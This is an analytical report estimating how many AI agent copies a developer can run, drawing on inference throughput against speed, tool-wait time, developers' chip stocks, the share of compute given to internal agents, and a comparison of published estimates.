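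| Tokens per second for each agent | Total tokens per second per chip | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (vLLM's run) | 83,000 | 21 |
| 100 | 65,387 | at most 17 |
| 150 | 18,646 | at most 5 |
| 200 | 3,017 | at most 0.8 |

Doubling each user's speed from 100 to 200 tokens a second cuts total throughput by more than 95%. The measurements come from different setups and are noisy. For example, SemiAnalysis lists a lower total at 75 tokens a second than at 100. But throughput also falls with speed on other models. With GLM 5.3, a model of 744 billion weights, SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens a second per GB300 when each user got 130, and 5,558 when each got 224.

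Each chip runs fewer agents at higher speeds because smaller batches make each step faster but leave fewer agents to share each read of the weights. Operators can also shorten the step by spreading a model over more chips, which again means fewer agents per chip. Any estimate of how many copies a developer could run should therefore state a speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, moving from 60 to 200 tokens a second cuts the number at least 25-fold. This matters far more than whether racks achieve 30% or 75% of their rated bandwidth, which is disputed.

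### The ceiling on one agent's speed

Giving one agent an entire rack speeds it up less than one might expect, because fixed delays take up most of each step. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights per token, or 16 GB at half a byte each. At the bandwidth that Epoch AI estimates a GB200 rack achieves in practice, reading those weights takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while the fixed delays in each step take 5 milliseconds. A lone agent would therefore get about 200 steps a second, and doubling the bandwidth would barely change that.

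These delays are hard to avoid because the work has to happen in order. A token must pass through every layer before the model can start the next one, and in most layers the chips have to exchange results. Each read from memory also begins with a short wait before any data arrives. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while this wait hasn't shortened.

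Measured speeds for a single agent roughly match this arithmetic. *InferenceX, explained*, a summary of SemiAnalysis data by the software company Morph, lists 220 tokens a second for Kimi K3 and 334 for GLM 5.2 on B300 chips. Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per step, so an agent can generate more tokens a second than the chip runs steps.

Better software can also raise the maximum speed for each user. Ordinary serving software launches many small programs on the chip for every token. TileRT compiles the whole decode stage into one program that runs continuously, so that computing, memory reads and communication overlap. According to SemiAnalysis, TileRT reached up to 500 tokens a second for each user with GLM-5 on a single server of B200s, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software.

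### Fast modes and specialised chips

Developers now sell speed as an option. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model in "a faster inference configuration", but doesn't promise a shorter wait for the first token. Anthropic doesn't explain the configuration, though smaller batches are an obvious candidate. In a February 2026 announcement quoted by Willison, the company said its own teams had already been building with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast.

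That version cost customers six times the normal price. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges twice the normal price for the same speed-up, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists fast mode at twice the normal price. If prices tracked hardware use, an agent that wrote 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token would take up five times as much hardware while it ran. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro measurements, going from 58 to 150 tokens a second similarly cuts the number of agents per chip from 21 to fewer than 5. But prices also reflect competition and what customers will pay, so the agreement may be partly luck.

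Much higher speeds require different chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, which it says is up to 14 times the standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, close to the speeds in vLLM's results. The service uses chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer with fast memory built in, so the weights don't have to be read from separate HBM. Six months earlier, OpenAI had used Cerebras chips only for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and less capable model that ran at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

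Nvidia reports that its own specialised product, the Groq 3 LPX, runs Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens a second with contexts of 100,000 tokens. But that model has only about a fiftieth as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Specialised chips weaken the trade-off between speed and the number of agents, because a developer can run a small group of very fast agents on them without slowing the rest. But these chips are scarce. OpenAI launched Ultrafast to a select group of customers, saying it would widen access as capacity grew, and described "a group of developers" testing it inside the company. General-purpose racks are also getting better at running models at high speeds. Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second, though SemiAnalysis had yet to review the tests. The GB300's throughput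 has already fallen a long way at that speed, so the new rack's advantage is probably much smaller at 30 or 50 tokens a second.

### Time that faster tokens don't save

When an agent generates tokens faster, its work speeds up by a smaller factor because it also has to wait for tools. Ignoring the wait for the first token, a typical turn from AA-AgentPerf, with 150 tokens of output and a tool that runs for one second, takes 8.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second and 1.8 seconds at 180. An agent that writes nine times as fast therefore gets through its turns less than five times as fast. At 750 tokens a second, the turn still takes 1.2 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the tool.

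If *g* is the share of an agent's time that goes into generating text, and generation becomes *s* times faster, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *g* + *g* ÷ *s*)**

If an agent spends half its time generating tokens, a service that generates them 14 times as fast makes the agent only 1.9 times as fast overall, and no service could make it more than twice as fast.

Research agents may gain even less. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes writing an experiment that then runs for eight hours. Ultrafast would cut the total time by less than 4%. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let researchers who now run experiments overnight go through several rounds in a working day. This seems plausible if the model's writing and analysis take up most of the night, or if the experiments mainly consist of running the model. It won't work for training runs, which Ultrafast doesn't shorten.

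A developer loses little by running agents slowly if they spend most of their time waiting, and it can then run many more of them at once. Fast agents make the most sense when a person is waiting for the result, or when each step depends on the one before and the tools are quick. For example, OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs and look for the cause.

### A hundred agents for a month

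One small team has published the cost of running a large group of agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger and about two other people ran roughly 100 instances of Codex to work on OpenClaw, the open-source agent he created. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, sorted duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. Some listened to the team's meetings and started work on features as people discussed them. In 30 days, the agents made 7.6 million requests and processed 603 billion tokens, mostly with GPT-5.5. OpenAI, which Steinberger joined in February 2026, paid the bill of $1,305,088.81.

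On average, each agent sent a request every 34 seconds, with about 79,000 tokens per request. In vLLM's DeepSeek V4 Pro run, each agent would have sent one roughly every 36 seconds, based on about 3,900 tokens a second per agent and 142,000 tokens per request. The benchmark's load therefore looks realistic for agents that work around the clock, at least on software maintenance.

Most of the money paid for fast mode. Steinberger said that turning it off would cut the cost by 70%, according to The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month*. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the cost would fall to around $300,000, a cut of 77%. OpenAI's *Speed* page implies a saving of 60%, since it lists fast mode for GPT-5.5 at 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the credits, but that page covers Codex subscriptions, and Steinberger's team paid by the token. With a 70% saving, the same budget would have bought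 more than three times as much work at the standard speed.

The bill is a much weaker guide to how many chips the agents occupied. At standard speed, it would have been $4 to $5.50 per agent-hour. vLLM estimates that owning and running the chips in its AgentX tests cost $27.72 an hour for 256 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about $0.11 per agent-hour, and $36.96 an hour for 48 agents with Kimi K3, or about $0.77 per agent-hour. GPT-5.5 may need more hardware than either model, but its price also includes OpenAI's profit margin and other costs. At the measured rates of 3 to 21 agents per chip, 100 agents at ordinary speed would need between 5 and 33 GB300s, less than half of one rack.

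## How much computing power a developer has, and how much could go to agents

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had enough Nvidia Blackwell chips to fill about 6,000 racks. That number is an inference, because developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals for five large American developers. The estimates include both owned and rented chips, used for research, training and serving customers.

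| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years.

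### From electricity to chips

How much computing power a megawatt supports depends on the chips. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s, which are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s.

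OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This gives about three chips of the older Hopper generation for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. Leaving out a few even older chips, 1.74 million H100e is about 640,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells would fill about 6,000 racks of 72.

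Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch thinks it probably meant the power of the computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that it included cooling and other overheads. In that case, the total would be just over a million H100e. The total can also be estimated from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods differ more, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

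The estimate for Anthropic starts from a guess by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less arithmetic per watt than Blackwell. Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, which fits poorly with having about three quarters as much power, though Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. Amazon's data centres give the estimate some support. Epoch estimates that one campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

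Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, so the main question for them is the lab's share. Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e installed and working, and assigns 46% to DeepMind, with a range of 32% to 67%. For Meta it assigns about half of 1.7 million, since the rest mostly selects advertisements and posts, and calls its range for that share "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips in its Colossus data centres near Memphis. (The documentation puts its median at 635,000, slightly above the figure in the table.)

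### The stock in 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 GW by then. Epoch thinks these forecasts suggest roughly fourfold growth in H100e, which would take OpenAI to about 7 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

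An estimate based on power is slightly lower. If OpenAI added 3.1 to 4.1 GW of GB200s to what it already had, it would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Six million is therefore a reasonable round number if the power forecasts were about right.

Anthropic's computing power is easier to estimate from spending, because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

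At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, $40 billion a year pays for 1.8 to 3 million H100e. If the number of H100e grew as fast as the spending, it would reach 3 to 5 million by the end of December. The lower end is more likely because Anthropic paid high prices for some of this capacity. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2.

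SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e left for its own use in mid-2026. Google's computing power has probably changed a great deal, since its chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google-designed chips in the third quarter. That is more than OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, though some of the chips go to Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic.

### Why H100e is a poor guide to agents

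Epoch AI's (2026) definition of H100e leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 141 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB, and 43% more bandwidth. Counting memory instead wouldn't show how many agents a chip can run either. A GB200 has slightly less memory and bandwidth per H100e than an H100, yet by the AA-AgentPerf counts, the related GB300 ran about 16 times as many agents per H100e as an H200. The GB300 benefits from better tuning and fast links across its rack, and it can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 can't.

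So the 640,000 Hoppers that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025 made up over a third of its H100e, but they may not have let it run many more agents on a very large model. They would be more useful for smaller models, or for experiments that the agents start. The same benchmarks provide no direct evidence about Trainium2, which is a serious gap for anyone estimating Anthropic's capacity.

The number of agents that can run per H100e also depends on the model. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic agents need, relative to memory size and bandwidth, varies substantially with the task and the model's design. An agent that reads long documents and writes little needs a different balance of arithmetic and memory from one that writes thousands of lines of code.

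Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

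Dividing one by the other implies that an average H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the same improvement applied to a developer whose H100e total quadrupled, its capacity for agents would grow about sevenfold. This is a rough guide, since 1.8 is an average over all chips sold and a developer's mix may differ. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, so the faster growth seems unlikely to be just a product of how Li built the index.

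### How developers divide their chips

According to Epoch AI's reading of figures OpenAI had shown investors, the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on computing to serve customers. Research and development took almost three quarters of the combined spending. In 2025 the split was about even, which left around 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and development by the end of the year.

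The final training runs that produce a company's released models take a small part of its research budget. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of Epoch's ranges for chips, time and price imply a cost of about $400 million. Most of the rest of OpenAI's research budget went to experiments and to training runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

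The GPT-4.5 cluster was equal to between a tenth and a quarter of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and when the training run ended, other research teams would also have wanted those chips. This weakens the argument that the end of a training run leaves a developer with a huge cluster and nothing to train. A company that wants to run agents on most of its research chips has to take them from experiments.

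Anthropic also spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025, according to Epoch. Serving customers has probably taken a growing share since. In 2025 the company had $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, or 66 cents of revenue per dollar of computing. In the first half of 2026 it had $1.82 in revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, and in the third quarter about $1.70. Higher prices or lower serving costs could also have raised the ratio, so the increase doesn't prove that the share for research and training fell.

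None of these figures show internal agents separately. Most of their use presumably counts as research, but an agent that maintains the company's website might count as something else.

### Which chips a developer could switch

The same chip can train a model, run an experiment or run an agent. To switch, a developer mostly has to stop one program, load the model's weights and start another. According to DeepSeek's overview of its public service, the company switches servers from customer use to research and training every night, when demand is low.

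Some training already closely resembles running agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The chips that generate those attempts already have the model loaded and the serving software running, so they would be among the easiest to switch to internal agents. Chips in the middle of a long training run are harder to reassign, because the whole run may have to stop or slow down. Experiments fall in between, because a developer can pause them one at a time but then waits longer for the results.

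A developer may have no operational control over the chips that other companies use to serve its models, so it may be unable to switch them to running its own agents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. The chips behind these services made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025, and Epoch's total for Anthropic includes them. Microsoft's chips for OpenAI models might have added as much as 25% to OpenAI's total, but Epoch probably leaves them out.

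### What would change the share

A developer has a good reason to run more internal agents when its newest model is unreleased. The model earns nothing from customers yet, so its only immediate return comes from the work it does inside the company. If that work speeds up research, a developer in a close race may decide to give up a few weeks of experiments to free computing power for agents.

Companies have already moved computing power for competitive reasons. In 2025, while hiring researchers from rivals, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the company's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". The promise was about research in general, not agents, but it suggests that a chief executive can shift a large share of a company's chips fairly quickly.

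However, a developer that keeps chips for its own agents gives up the revenue they could earn from customers. From October 2026, Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. At that price, keeping 110,000 chips for agents would mean giving up $11 billion a year. Although SpaceX has a frontier developer of its own, by mid-2026 it was renting about a fifth of its computing power to Anthropic, one of that developer's main competitors.

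A shortage of computing power makes the choice harder, because a developer can't rent more chips at the usual price. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record investment. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic was likely to suffer for having underestimated this growth.

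Anthropic's third-quarter results support Kim, though not conclusively. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term rentals turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A company that has to rent chips at short notice is unlikely to have many to spare for internal agents. But the same results would also fit a company that had given its agents so many chips that it had to rent more for customers.

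Long contracts can make internal agents cheaper. A developer typically pays for the contracted chips whether or not it uses them, so agents that run only when customers leave chips idle cost little extra. Research agents can often wait a few hours for a quiet period. Rijo puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, and OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts too.

The table below shows what different shares would mean for OpenAI if research still takes half of its computing power. The shares are assumptions, and the last column uses the rough figure of 6 million H100e.

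| Share given to internal agents | Cost to other research | H100e at the end of 2025 | H100e at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth of research computing | 87,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% | Two fifths of research computing | 350,000 | 1.2 million |
| 50% | All research computing | 870,000 | 3 million |

A developer could probably sustain the first of these indefinitely, and the second for as long as the agents' work seemed worth more than the experiments it displaced. Giving agents half of all computing power would make sense only for a short time, on problems that need reasoning or coding but few experiments. Otherwise the agents would soon run out of useful work, because no chips would be left for testing their ideas.

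## Estimates of the number of copies one developer could run

By the end of 2026, OpenAI could probably run between 200,000 and a million agents on a tenth of its chips using a frontier model. With an efficient open model, the same chips could run about 12 million. Published estimates range from 300,000 to 1.9 billion copies, mainly because they measure different things on very different amounts of hardware.

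### A worked estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI is a convenient example because it mostly rents Nvidia chips, which the agent benchmarks cover best. Its chips are from different generations, so the first step is to convert them to an equivalent number of GB300s.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this equals about 700,000 GB300s. That figure overstates how many agents OpenAI could run, because about 640,000 of its chips were Hoppers. On the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, an H200 (a Hopper chip) ran 1.4 agents and a GB300 ran 57.5, so the Hoppers together would run about as many agents as 16,000 GB300s. OpenAI also had about 430,000 Blackwells. Counting each of them as one GB300 gives a total of about 450,000 GB300-equivalents, which is slightly high because some were earlier Blackwells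 with less memory.

A rough estimate of OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2026 is 6 million H100-equivalents. If everything it added during the year was Blackwell, it gained about 1.7 million chips and ended the year with the equivalent of about 2.1 million GB300s, enough to fill almost 30,000 racks.

Skipping this step and multiplying OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts by Nvidia's advertised agents per megawatt would more than double the answer, because Nvidia's benchmark evidently leaves out much of the power that a developer's gigawatts include. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 next to the 57.5 per chip, which implies about 940 watts per chip. A GB200 with its share of the server draws about 2,090 watts.

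The measured rate for the efficient open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is 57.5 agents per chip at about 30 tokens a second. Nobody outside the frontier developers can measure their models in the same way, but Epoch AI's worldwide totals allow an indirect estimate. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents. Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same hardware. If they used the rate of 57.5 agents per chip, the hardware amounts to about 33 million GB300s, and each could run between one and five frontier agents.

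That rate is an inference, but it fits other evidence. Thirty-three million GB300s equal about 83 million H100e, and AI 2027 separately forecast that the industry would produce 96 million H100e in the same three years. If Li and Bye had used the 21 agents per chip from the AgentX benchmark, they would have needed 90 million GB300s, more than twice that forecast in H100e. Kimi K3, the largest open model in vLLM's AgentX results, ran at 3 agents per chip, in the middle of the one-to-five range. Part of that range could still come from uncertainty about the number of chips, in which case the true range per chip is narrower.

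Li and Bye also seem to have assumed expensive agents. They calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among a fifth of the frontier agents running nonstop, that is $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which revenue estimate is paired with which number of agents. Peter Steinberger's hundred Codex agents would have cost $4 to $5.50 an hour each at standard speed. If a developer's internal agents work at that slower pace, one agent per chip is probably too low an estimate.

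| Share of OpenAI's chips, end of 2026 | GB300-equivalents | Agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,000 | 1.2 million | 21,000–105,000 |
| 10% | 210,000 | 12 million | 210,000–1.05 million |
| 100% | 2.1 million | 120 million | 2.1–10.5 million |

At the end of 2025, every number in the table would have been about a fifth as large.

The bottom row is an upper bound, since a developer that reached it would have stopped serving customers, training models and running experiments. The first row requires only 1% of the developer's chips. Even with the frontier model that needs the most compute per agent, that share would run 21,000 agents, or several for each person on OpenAI's staff.

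A developer can give its hardest tasks to its largest model and routine ones to a smaller model that runs many more agents per chip. Its total would then fall between the two columns of agents, and it could change from week to week without any change in hardware.

### What moves the answer

The next table is based on 210,000 chips, a tenth of OpenAI's stock, and changes one input at a time. The rows start from different numbers because the measurements come from different tests.

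| Input | Change | Agents on 210,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | DeepSeek V4 Pro from 58 to 200 tokens a second | 4.4 million → under 170,000 |
| Chip generation | DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s instead of GB300s | 12 million → 290,000 |
| Model | Kimi K3 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 60 tokens a second | 4.4 million → 630,000 |
| Context length | Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens instead of 25,000 (calculated) | 12 million → 2.3 million |
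| Size of the weights | 3 TB instead of Kimi K2.6's 0.5 TB (calculated) | 2.3 million → 700,000 |

The calculated rows extend the figures that Epoch AI used for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack.

In practice, the number of copies depends most on how fast each one runs. The difference between chip generations is larger in theory, at 41-fold, but by the end of 2026 a developer that has been buying Blackwells gets nearly all its agent capacity from them. The developer can also adjust its agents' speed by changing a setting, while its stock of chips can't change much in a week.

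For outsiders, the model is the larger source of uncertainty. A chip could run anywhere from 1 to 57.5 agents, although the higher figure is for a model designed to be cheap to run.

Forkast reports that AMD's MI355X ran 3,551 agents per megawatt on AA-AgentPerf at 20 tokens a second, about a twenty-sixth of the result for Nvidia's GB300. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system without the vendor's tuning, so much of the gap may come from software. But a developer that had not yet tuned its software for a new kind of chip would face the same problem.

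An older test, in which every request starts from scratch with 8,000 tokens of input, gives much lower counts. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 255 output tokens a second per B200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro when each user gets 75 tokens a second, which is 3.4 instances per chip. When each user gets 100 tokens a second, the chip's output falls to 117 tokens a second, or 1.2 instances, so raising the speed by a third cuts the number of copies by almost two thirds.

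The same model ran at 3.4 instances per chip in this older test and 21 in AgentX. The speeds and chips differ somewhat, but most of the difference comes from how much of the time the agents were generating text. In vLLM's AgentX run, each agent sent a request about every 36 seconds, and the median request in that benchmark produces 444 tokens, so an agent with a nominal speed of 58 tokens a second averaged only about 12. At any moment, about four or five of the 21 agents on a chip were generating text, and the rest were waiting for a tool or for the server to process their input. The chip's total output, about 260 tokens a second, was nearly the same as in the older test.

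So a developer with 630,000 agents open might have only about 130,000 producing text. Either count is a legitimate measure of how many copies are running, and published estimates use both.

### From instances to workers

Comparing agents with a human workforce requires a definition of one worker. The three methods in use give values for one instance that range from a fifth of a worker to six workers.

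The simplest method counts hours. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a "digital employee" as one that works eight hours a day, five days a week, like a person, and carries a task through without waiting for human commands. Under that definition, hardware that can keep one instance going continuously can support 4.2 digital employees in shifts. Li and Bye count in the opposite direction. They take 33 to 171 million agents running nonstop and say that these would match the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. (The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.)

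A second method compares the number of tokens an agent writes with the number a person thinks. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 1.2 million in a working week. An agent averaging 12 tokens a second writes about 7.5 million tokens a week, roughly the number that six people think in a working week.

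This estimate treats a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought, and there's no strong reason to believe that. A model may write thousands of tokens to work out something that a person sees at once. In translation, though, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

The same article therefore also estimates how many tokens a given amount of work takes. METR has timed people on a set of software tasks, such as finding the fault in a program. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday of such tasks takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and a five-day week takes 4 to 40 million.

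At 3 agents per chip, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could run 630,000 frontier agents. The three methods give the following results for that number.

| Basis | Full-time workers per instance | 630,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4.2 | 2.6 million |
| Speed of human thought | 6 | 3.9 million |
| Tokens needed for METR's tasks | 0.2–1.9 | 120,000–1.2 million |

The last row is the most informative because it is based on finished work. However, it is out of date because it uses GPT-5, and a newer model may need more or fewer tokens for the same task. It also covers only tasks that the model can complete, and running more copies doesn't help with the parts of research where the model fails.

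Still, even the low estimate is large. Epoch AI guessed that all the frontier developers together employed about 10,000 people in 2025, not all of them researchers. A tenth of one company's chips would provide the equivalent of 120,000 workers, twelve times as many, on the tasks that agents can do.

### Why published estimates disagree

This table compares the main estimates. The last column divides each estimate by the total amount of hardware it is based on, where that total is available.

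| Estimate | What it counts | Hardware | Result | Instances per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | Copies of a human-level AI, each running for a year | The computing power that trained it | Several hundred million | – |
| Quoted in *Counting AGIs* (2024) | Copies of GPT-4 at 10 words a second | The chips that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 | – |
| devrandom (2024) | Instances at 40 tokens a second | 24,000 chips | 1.2 million | 50 |
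| AI 2027 (2025) | Copies at 50 times human thinking speed | 6% of the leading developer's chips, end of 2027 | 1 million | About 1 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Worker-equivalents | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million | 15 |
| Li and Bye (2026), frontier models | Continuously running agents | Chips shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | 0.4–2 |
| Li and Bye (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro | Continuously running agents | Chips shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion | 23 |

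Among the rows with a hardware total, the estimates differ by a factor of 1,900. Per H100e, they differ by a factor of about 125, so much of the disagreement is about whose chips to count. Li and Bye's totals cover all the new hardware in the world, while the million copies in AI 2027 run on a small share of one company's hardware.

Some estimates start from the size of the cluster that trained the model. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about how many copies of the first human-level AI there might be, quotes a speaker who calculated that GPT-4's developer could run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel. The speaker expected "a more extreme situation" if GPT-5 ran on the chips that trained it. But a developer can also use the chips that serve its customers, or rent more, so the size of the training cluster sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for internal use.

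#### Leaving out the cache

The highest estimate is 50 copies per chip, from devrandom's post on a "compute overhang", the surplus computing power a developer has when training ends. An important objection is that each copy needs its own KV cache.

Llama 3's 70 billion weights take up 70 GB at one byte each, which leaves 10 GB of an H100's memory. Fifty instances sharing that 10 GB would have 200 MB each. The model stores 2,048 one-byte values per token in each of its 80 layers, or about 164 KB per token. Each instance could therefore hold about 1,200 tokens of context, or two to three pages of text, which is less than a coding agent's instructions take up.

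Spreading one set of weights over a server of eight H100s would leave much more memory for caches, 570 GB in total. At the mean context in AA-AgentPerf, 27,000 tokens, each instance takes 4.4 GB, so about 130 fit on the server, or 16 per chip. The cluster of 24,000 chips could therefore hold about 390,000 instances instead of 1.2 million. Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit. If the server achieves 30% of its rated bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's fit to benchmark data, it can generate 40 tokens a second for only about 29 instances, and the cluster can run fewer than 90,000.

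The objection reduces devrandom's figure by a factor of 3 to 14. The argument still holds, because it would still be extraordinary for a company to have 90,000 copies of a human-level system available when a training run ends. Newer models need less cache per token, but they have far more weights, and agents' contexts have grown longer.

#### Arithmetic, tokens and brains

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million "digital workers" in 2025 used a different method. The article estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At 5 to 30% of their rated speed, these chips could do about 10^25 operations a day. The article assumed that GPT-5 used 50 to 300 billion weights at a time, so the model probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives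 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for software developers who use the models directly brings the total to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two approaches had a median of 19 trillion.

The conversion to workers added most of the uncertainty. At 240,000 tokens per human workday, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's work by 80 million people. An estimate based on METR's tasks puts the number at 2.4 to 24 million. Combining these gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is so wide that the median should be given little weight.

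By coincidence, the same tokens correspond to about 7 million instances. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for 7.3 million streams at 30 tokens a second. That is 15 streams per H100e, many times the number for frontier agents. The method is based on arithmetic operations and largely ignores memory, and much of the traffic it covers was chat with short contexts. According to a footnote in the article, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast text with long contexts can be generated, and a better estimation method would include bandwidth directly.

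Earlier researchers often divided a developer's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then 10^25 operations a day are equivalent to about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger.

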